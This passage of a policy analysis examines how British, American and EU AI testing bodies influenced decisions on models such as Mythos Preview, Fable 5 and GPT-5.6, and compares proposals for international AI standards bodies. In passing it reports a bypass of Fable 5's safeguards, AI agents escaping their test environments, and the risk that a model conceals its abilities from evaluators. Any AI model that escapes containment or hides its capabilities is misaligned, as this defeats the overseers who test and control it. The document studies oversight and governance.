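Developers are best placed to act on a test because they control the model and a working attack shows them what to repair. If they receive it before release, they can fix the weakness before the public is exposed to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way, citing its parent department's annual report.

Developers probably repaired many of these weaknesses, because they had invited the tests and had a commercial reason to avoid an embarrassing failure. But the total number of weaknesses doesn't show how many they repaired, how serious the weaknesses were, or whether the companies would have found them anyway. Repairs can reduce the risk to the public, but companies decide to make them, so they aren't evidence that a government changed course.

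In June 2026, Anthropic repaired the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a way around them. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said the classifier would stop the technique 99.9% of the time and that the US centre had stress-tested the new safeguards. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests from programmers.

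The American testers contributed here by checking a repair. An institute is well suited to this job, even when someone else has found the weakness, because the developer has an interest in declaring the problem solved. A government deciding whether a model can return to the market needs a second opinion on whether the fix worked.

### After the Mythos test

AISI's test of Mythos Preview comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The decision was what to tell British organisations about a new kind of attack. AISI could publish the advice itself, and did so in the month Anthropic announced the model. The evidence was strong enough because three complete runs showed that the attack was possible, and the recommended precautions were cheap compared with the possible damage.

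The advice was also modest. Businesses should install security updates whether or not Mythos exists, though the test gave them a stronger reason to do so quickly. AISI's publication does not show how many businesses changed what they did. The test also gave the government an independent check on Anthropic's claims. Without it, officials would have relied more on a company with a commercial interest in making its model look powerful.

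On 28 April Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", ARY News reported, and she connected this interest with the Mythos test. Her statement is evidence that the test improved Britain's standing, but she was promoting her own department's institute, and interest in cooperation is not yet a policy. An example of influence on a foreign decision would be a French or Canadian minister citing the test result when ordering power companies to strengthen their defences.

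The link to the G7 is weaker. When the leaders gave finance and cyber officials their tasks in Evian in June, they cited the rapid progress of frontier models in general. On the eve of that statement, Kirton (2026) wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that the release of Mythos had "shocked" all of the leaders by exposing their countries' weak cyber defences. He did not mention AISI in that account.

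Kirton's account supports the view that Mythos affected the summit, but he is an outside observer and got at least one detail wrong. He described the American restrictions that preceded the meeting as an executive order banning foreign access to the best American models, when they were imposed by a letter from the Commerce Department to one company.

Officials may well complete the Evian tasks. According to Kirton, G7 members' compliance with the digital commitments from their 2025 summit, including those on AI and quantum computing, averaged 91%. But the Evian tasks are mostly to discuss risks, share information and identify good practice. Officials can complete them without deciding how to respond when a model passes a particular test, so full compliance would not show that test results had changed a policy.

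### Tests and model releases in the United States

The American centre, then called CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences, so its findings can readily reach an official who can affect a release. Two decisions in the summer of 2026 show what this closeness can achieve and how little outsiders may learn about the reasons behind such decisions.

Amazon, rather than CAISI, supplied the information that led to the Fable 5 restrictions of 12 June. Its report of one bypass affected government policy faster than any institute's published test has. It immediately reached people who had the power to act and were willing to do so. It is less clear whether the report was strong enough to justify the decision, since Anthropic called the bypass simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

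CAISI's role became public when the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this correctly, CAISI's overall verdict cannot explain both the restrictions and their removal, because it was favourable both to the safeguards in place when the department imposed the restrictions and to the ones that replaced them. Between the two decisions, Anthropic blocked the specific technique and made promises to the government.

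Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to both kinds of reason. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In his letter to the company, he listed its commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (TechCentral, *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

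Anthropic also offered the government wider early access to models that could affect national security, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Testing was therefore both a reason to lift the restrictions and something the government gained for the future as part of the settlement. It is less clear that any single test result was decisive.

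OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the government approved customers case by case. About 20 vetted partners took part, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions. After the tests, the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release, according to a Reuters report carried by Outlook Business in *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. The clearance came no more than 12 days after the preview began.

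This is the best example of a government waiting for its institute before a release. There was a specific decision, the recipient was in the same department, and the institute finished its work before the public got the model. Only the fourth condition is uncertain, because neither the results nor the standard the department applied is public. OpenAI said the strongest version, Sol, was below the "Critical" cyber threshold, but OpenAI set that threshold and made the assessment itself.

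CAISI's tests may have shown officials that the model was safe enough, or they may have been a formality while officials negotiated with the company. Kundu writes that the government also wanted time for its intelligence agencies to look for threats. The decision may therefore have rested partly on their advice. There would be much better evidence that CAISI's findings matter if it reported a serious problem and the department then delayed the model. Even a favourable result would be informative if the government published the standard in advance, because outsiders could see what the model had to pass.

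Companies want more predictability too. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, and Cybersecurity Dive reported calls for more formal vetting of models after the dispute over Fable. A published standard would also help foreign institutes, which could then tell whether their own results were relevant to an American decision.

### Legal powers in the EU

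Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

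Under the Act, a test result can have direct legal consequences. Article 91 allows the Office to request documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

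The Office took the first of these steps within a month. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its tests.

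The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says it approached both firms in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both dates could be correct, since each company received two requests. The Commission had their replies by 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

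Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Office therefore asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. An institute that only tests models could not answer these questions. Legal powers help most with this kind of evidence because it is in the developer's records.

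The Act also makes some testing less dependent on companies' goodwill. Virkkunen said that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, and the Office asked the companies how they had done so. A European official can therefore demand an explanation from a company that has arranged no independent test, while Britain's AISI can only ask the company to cooperate.

These are real advantages, but the case does not yet show that government testing leads to better decisions when the testers also have legal powers. The Office began asking questions in response to incidents that others had found. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, while a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known to have led to a restriction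 or a fine.

Even the replies do not clearly prove that the new powers work. The Act distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. The companies may have answered because they feared a fine, wanted good relations with the Commission, or both.

The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx, experts considered the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks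 of developing them. A company that did this poorly could therefore have broken the Act even if the test itself was exempt.

The outcome matters because AI agents now cause some of the most serious incidents before a model is on sale. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Office will have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones before release, when the danger first appears.

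A small staff and political pressure may also limit the Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. President Trump, however, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. To restrict a leading American model, the Office would need evidence that could withstand both a legal challenge and a trade dispute.

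The Commission's process has also been slower than the American one. More than four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face in July and the companies' replies. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Commission must build a case it can defend in court, while the US government was negotiating informally with one company. But a government that needs to stop an imminent release can't wait four months. It would need a quick test and a rule agreed beforehand on what to do with the result.

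### The critics and the defenders

Critics of the institutes point first to their lack of power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AISI has a weak claim to legitimacy because ministers created it without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months. When the paper appeared, Parliament had still not passed a law requiring evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI relies on developers' goodwill, which proved uncertain when its access was interrupted for 17 days.

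The cases support this criticism. AISI depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview and could not have blocked the model's release if the test had revealed something worse. But the American cases complicate the argument that an institute needs its own legal powers. CAISI cannot block a release either, yet its tests preceded two major decisions because another part of its department was prepared to use export controls and political pressure. An institute with no power of its own can still have influence if it has a reliable link to a body that does have power.

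A duty to submit models for testing would not be enough either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a model might conceal its abilities from evaluators. A government with strong legal powers would then see no reason to use them. This risk is a good argument for investing in better tests alongside new laws, but not for delaying the laws, because developers' records can reveal problems that a model hides in a test.

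The paper overstates the case when it calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" on the grounds that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. The American centre is not listed as a participant in the later exercises, but three months after the paper appeared, the Network published guidance based largely on an American draft. The members still coordinate their methods, although this has not led them to coordinate decisions.

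Critics also complain that findings are too technical or arrive too late. The Mythos test is a counterexample to both points, because within weeks AISI turned a complicated experiment into advice any company could follow. The complaint is stronger for incidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. At the G7, the problem is that leaders asked for work on frontier models without saying which finding should lead to which action.

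Defenders reply that an institute can be valuable without forcing a decision. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective and credit it with bringing technical experts into government despite paying less than the private sector. They also think it could be an honest broker between countries because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers.

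There is good evidence that institutes give governments early warning, although it comes mainly from the Mythos case. Governments also have good reason to employ their own testers. Without them, a government would have struggled to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and the US government needed people who could examine a repaired safeguard within days. Such expertise does not guarantee a good decision, however. American officials helped to test Fable 5 before its release, and the US government still restricted it three days after launch.

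It is plausible that institutes get developers to fix weaknesses without publicity, but this is hard for outsiders to check because a developer may not want to announce that its safeguards were weak. AISI could make the claim easier to judge, without exposing anyone, by publishing annual figures on how many serious weaknesses it reported before release, what share developers repaired in time, and what share its own testers confirmed as repaired. Parliament would then know whether voluntary access was reducing risk and how often developers had released a model despite a warning.

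## Would common standards or an international body with powers work better?

Common standards could make institutes' findings easier to compare and use, and governments can develop them without a treaty. But a standard binds a developer only if a law, contract or regulator requires the developer to follow it. None of the main proposals would create an international body with legal power over developers everywhere. The proposals that could realistically be enforced all depend on national governments to enforce them.

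The table compares six proposals, two of them from leading developers. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Another would copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental group that combats money laundering.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests or reviews | Who enforces | Who is left out | Role of the institutes |
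|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal international standards | Experts from national standards bodies | Companies or outside auditors | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Countries and groups that can't spare experts | Advice and test methods |
| Hassabis's US-led body | The body, under a board that includes independent experts | The body, US agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first, later the US government | Foreign governments have no stated seat | None stated for foreign institutes |
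| SAFA | The companies' new authority | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA itself | No public authority | Governments; at first Meta and many open-weight developers | Division of work with the US centre unsettled |
| Reviews modelled on the FATF | Member governments | Officials from other countries, who review governments | Members, through a public list and its consequences | Depends on the membership | Reviewers |
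| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody; the panel reviews evidence | Nobody | Nobody | No UN member | Published evidence |
| Middle powers with shared market rules | Participating governments | Their institutes and outside auditors | National regulators | The United States and China | Main testers |

### How experts make a technical standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's technical standards. They are private organisations in which each country has one member, usually its national standards body. Their joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42.

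A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. If the members vote for it and enough of them promise to provide experts, a working group writes a draft, which the subcommittee revises until there is broad agreement. The national bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years, and members typically revise a standard every five years.

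If AISI wanted a standard requiring every test report to state the token limit and the scoring rule, it would have to persuade Britain's standards body to propose it, because that body holds the country's seat. The body could also nominate an AISI specialist to the working group. If the members accepted the proposal in early 2027, the standard might appear in 2030.

AI models could change enormously in three years. If the time horizon for cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 200-fold over that period. Even at the earlier estimate of eight months, it would grow about 23-fold. A formal standard should therefore require evaluators to state their token limit but not set one, because any figure would be out of date before the standard was published.

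Standards are voluntary, but governments can refer to them in law. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company can show that it meets a legal requirement by following an officially listed standard that covers it. An institute with no powers of its own can therefore affect what companies must do by improving such a standard.

### Three models from 2024

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that institutes are well placed to help because they combine technical expertise with the credibility of a government body. She compared three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help and rated each for speed, legitimacy and expertise.

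| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for working out how models reach their answers |

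Fort was right that the first group could move quickly. The Network turned the American draft on automated tests into joint guidance in only about six months. But that guidance is voluntary and sets no thresholds, although she thought thresholds were what this group could agree on most easily. She assumed that the signatories had similar values and attitudes to risk, but by September the United States and Britain disagreed even about when British testers should receive a new American model.

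The second group's prospects have worsened within the institutes. China has not joined the Network, and the US centre's tasks now include assessing rival countries' systems. Fort had already called American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies the main obstacle. She suggested that the US institute could instead work directly with a Chinese counterpart, which would keep the group small.

SC 42 is slower but already has the members that a worldwide standard needs. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, including China, and had published 31 AI standards. Fort says its members mostly lack deep expertise in AI, which makes it easier for companies to dominate the work. Institutes could help prevent this by advising their national standards bodies in the public interest.

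Fort's models can also work in sequence. The Network could draft a method quickly, test it in a joint exercise and then submit it to SC 42. The Network's guidance on automated tests would be a good candidate, because the members have already found many of the practical problems. Keeping the Network's version would also be useful because anyone can read it for free, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards.

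### The proposal from Evian

The heads of the leading AI companies argued for common standards at a lunch with the G7 leaders in Evian on 17 June 2026, but no binding commitments followed. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted a US-led coalition, which Canada supported, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a standing international body to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially.

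OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that creating standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This would give governments a strong reason to join, but it would also make it hard for them to refuse an American rule they disliked, because they might lose that access.

Hassabis published a detailed plan on 14 July. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. As set out by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the plan would work as follows:

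1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets the scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body assesses dangerous abilities and signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security.
4. Once the process has proved reliable, a model must pass it before its developer can deploy it in the US market.

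The international body would update its tests about every three months at first and eventually write its own secret test questions. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The US centre has little money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more, according to the Associated Press. A richer body could run much larger tests, but most of its income would come from the companies it reviews.

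In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former US government AI officials and a co-author compare this problem to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but use only non-industry money to define what counts as "safe" and "tested". This division is sensible because companies have the most to gain from influencing those definitions.

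The same article predicts that allies will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Hassabis hoped his plan would lead to shared international rules, but he gave foreign governments no part in writing the first version. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that the only incentive for foreign developers was access to the US market. That is a considerable incentive, but only for companies that sell there.

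### From a public regulator to a private authority

The White House considered a body of this kind, but work stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to a report by The Information relayed in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

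The companies hoped to launch SAFA, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. In September, its planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US centre.

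SAFA could still help the institutes. If it based its incident rules on the OECD's 29 criteria, for example, companies' reports would be easier to compare with governments' records. But it would lack the federal supervision that gave Hassabis's plan its claim to public authority. A developer that disliked SAFA's verdict could leave or refuse to join, unless customers or a law required it to take part. Bills in Congress would require audits and tests before release, but none had become law by late 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

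Brookings replied to the Evian proposal on 1 July, before Hassabis published his plan. It advised the G7 leaders to accept the idea only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Hassabis's plan partly meets the condition on enforcement, because developers would eventually need to pass the tests to enter the US market. It does not meet the condition on participation, because its board would include technical experts and open-source representatives but have no places reserved for consumer groups, workers or foreign governments.

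The Brookings article also proposes that the standards cover how companies behave in the market, including whether smaller developers can get computing power. These questions are important for competition authorities, but safety institutes have little evidence on them. Combining market rules with tests for cyberattacks would give more companies a reason to oppose the whole scheme. Governments could involve civil society in choosing which risks to test without making the same body responsible for competition.

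### How the FATF gets countries to comply

The Brookings article names the FATF as a precedent for enforceable standards. The G7 founded the FATF at the Paris summit in July 1989, and the FATF issued its 40 recommendations against money laundering the next year. It added rules on terrorist financing in 2001. The recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them. The FATF's secretariat is at the OECD in Paris, although the two organisations are separate.

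Checks on compliance begin with peer review. Officials from other countries check whether a government has the laws the recommendations require, then visit the country to find out whether those laws work in practice. The members discuss the officials' report before the FATF publishes it.

The reviewers assess governments rather than individual banks, so an AI version would assess whether a government can test frontier models, receive incident reports and act on a serious finding. The institutes could supply reviewers, who already know each other's methods from joint exercises. But they would first need a standard to review against, because the Network's guidance covers how to test models, not what a government must be able to do.

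The FATF then uses public lists. A country with serious gaps usually gets a year to make progress before the FATF puts it on the "grey list" and monitors it more closely. The "black list" is for the few countries with the worst failings, such as North Korea and Iran.

The nearest AI counterpart is the OECD's list of organisations that have submitted Hiroshima reports, but it is weak because nobody checks the reports. A list of governments would be politically harder still. If the G7 applied a strict standard, most of its own members might fail the first review because they have no national institute or have one that can't require developers to provide a model.

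The lists work because they have economic consequences. Banks have to look more closely at business with high-risk countries, and some avoid it. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023 and left in October 2025 after completing 22 agreed actions.

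Access to frontier models and chips is the closest equivalent in AI to access to the banking system. A country that risked losing them would have good reason to improve its security and oversight. But most of this pressure would come from the United States, so it would do little to change American policy. Governments could put pressure on developers more evenly by buying only models that an institute or an approved auditor had tested.

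Even the FATF has trouble with powerful members. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners. The United States has never been on the grey list. Peer review of AI oversight would probably face the same problem with the United States, where it would matter most.

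Speed is another limit. South Africa's review was published in 2021, and the country was removed from the list about four years later. A similar process could help governments build competent institutes, but it would be too slow for deciding whether a developer should release a model next month.

### What the Basel Committee adds

The other precedent in the Brookings article is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. The central bank governors of a group of industrial countries known as the Group of Ten founded it at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. The article wrongly says that the G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee responded to that crisis with Basel III, a new set of rules first published in 2010.

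The date matters because the Brookings version makes such bodies look much quicker to build than they are. The committee did not agree on its first capital standard until 1988. When the 2008 crisis came, its members had already worked together for decades, while the AI institutes have had three years.

The Basel Committee resembles the Network more closely than the FATF does, because its members are specialist agencies. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but its members are central banks and bank supervisors, which can enforce an agreed rule at home or press their governments to adopt it. In the Network, only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers. Governments that want to copy Basel should start by giving their own regulators power over developers and linking the institutes to those regulators, because a new international secretariat could not make up for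 missing national laws.

National powers don't guarantee prompt action either. The Basel Committee agreed on the last major parts of Basel III in 2017 and planned for them to start in 2022. Britain later postponed most of its own rules to January 2027, partly because the United States had not yet settled its version. Countries that compete for the same industry have a reason to wait for each other, and AI developers would warn their governments against moving first.

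### The United Nations and the American objection

The United Nations is the widest group. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel reviews evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the dialogue lets governments compare their approaches. Neither body can test a model or give orders to a developer. Institutes can contribute published results, which would then reach countries that cannot test models themselves.

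The United States objects to global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel.

The objection has some force against a global regulator. Its staff would need access to unreleased models, and a leak could help criminals or a rival state. Governments that restrict free speech might also try to influence what models may say. But these concerns hardly apply to a panel that summarises published evidence. American officials in Evian discussed a US-led effort on global standards, according to Axios, so Washington seems to oppose mainly rules that others control, rather than all common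 rules.

China has asked for a global AI organisation open to every country, ITPro reported. China is not in the G7 or the Network, which leaves a large gap in any rule those groups adopt. Institutes can test Chinese open-weight models after release, but they can't expect Chinese developers to fix weaknesses beforehand or report incidents. If G7 countries delayed a dangerous model and a Chinese company released an equally capable one for anyone to download, the delay would give defenders some time but would not stop attackers from getting the same capability.

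The FATF and the Basel Committee both began as small groups of mostly rich countries and later admitted China, in 2007 and 2009 respectively. An AI group could do the same, but it would have to offer China something in return for compliance. Amodei's proposal in Evian would have excluded China from cooperation on the chip trade, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). If China stayed excluded whatever it did, the rules would give it no incentive to change. The United States may have good security reasons for keeping chips from China, but it can't offer them as a reward for compliance while it withholds them.

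### Middle powers and the G20

In April 2026, Liz Kendall described much narrower cooperation between Britain and "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She spoke of sharing the lessons of AISI's work and did not propose common rules. All three countries belong to the G7, so Britain could work with them without a new organisation. Kendall said this would not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States, whose five largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News.

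LaForge and Orr (2026) go much further in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, proposing that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. Of the proposals here, this one gives the institutes the largest role.

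Common standards or an international body with powers could work if enough large markets joined. A developer might keep a model out of Australia to avoid an extra test, but it would lose far more customers by leaving the EU, India and Japan at once. The governments would suffer too, because their businesses would have to do without the model during a dispute. The US government might also retaliate or tell developers not to hand over unreleased models, as it did with Britain in September.

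The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is a voluntary version. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The signatories could make these promises easier to check by naming institutes to do the tests and setting a deadline for access.

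Britain could propose something wider in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, India and Brazil. The government wants to use the presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to set out his ideas at the G20 summit in Florida in December 2026.

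A coalition of the willing would not need every G20 member to agree, so the United States could not block it by refusing to sign. But if the United States and China stayed out, the coalition would lack the two countries with the strongest developers. All of the Network's ten members except Kenya and Singapore also belong to the G20, so Britain could draw on their methods if the coalition decided to require tests.

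The full G20 could more plausibly agree on modest measures, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents and a contact in each government for urgent warnings. Neither would require a country to hand over a model or accept a foreign regulator. China could take part in both without joining the Network, and the institutes could help investigate the incidents governments reported.
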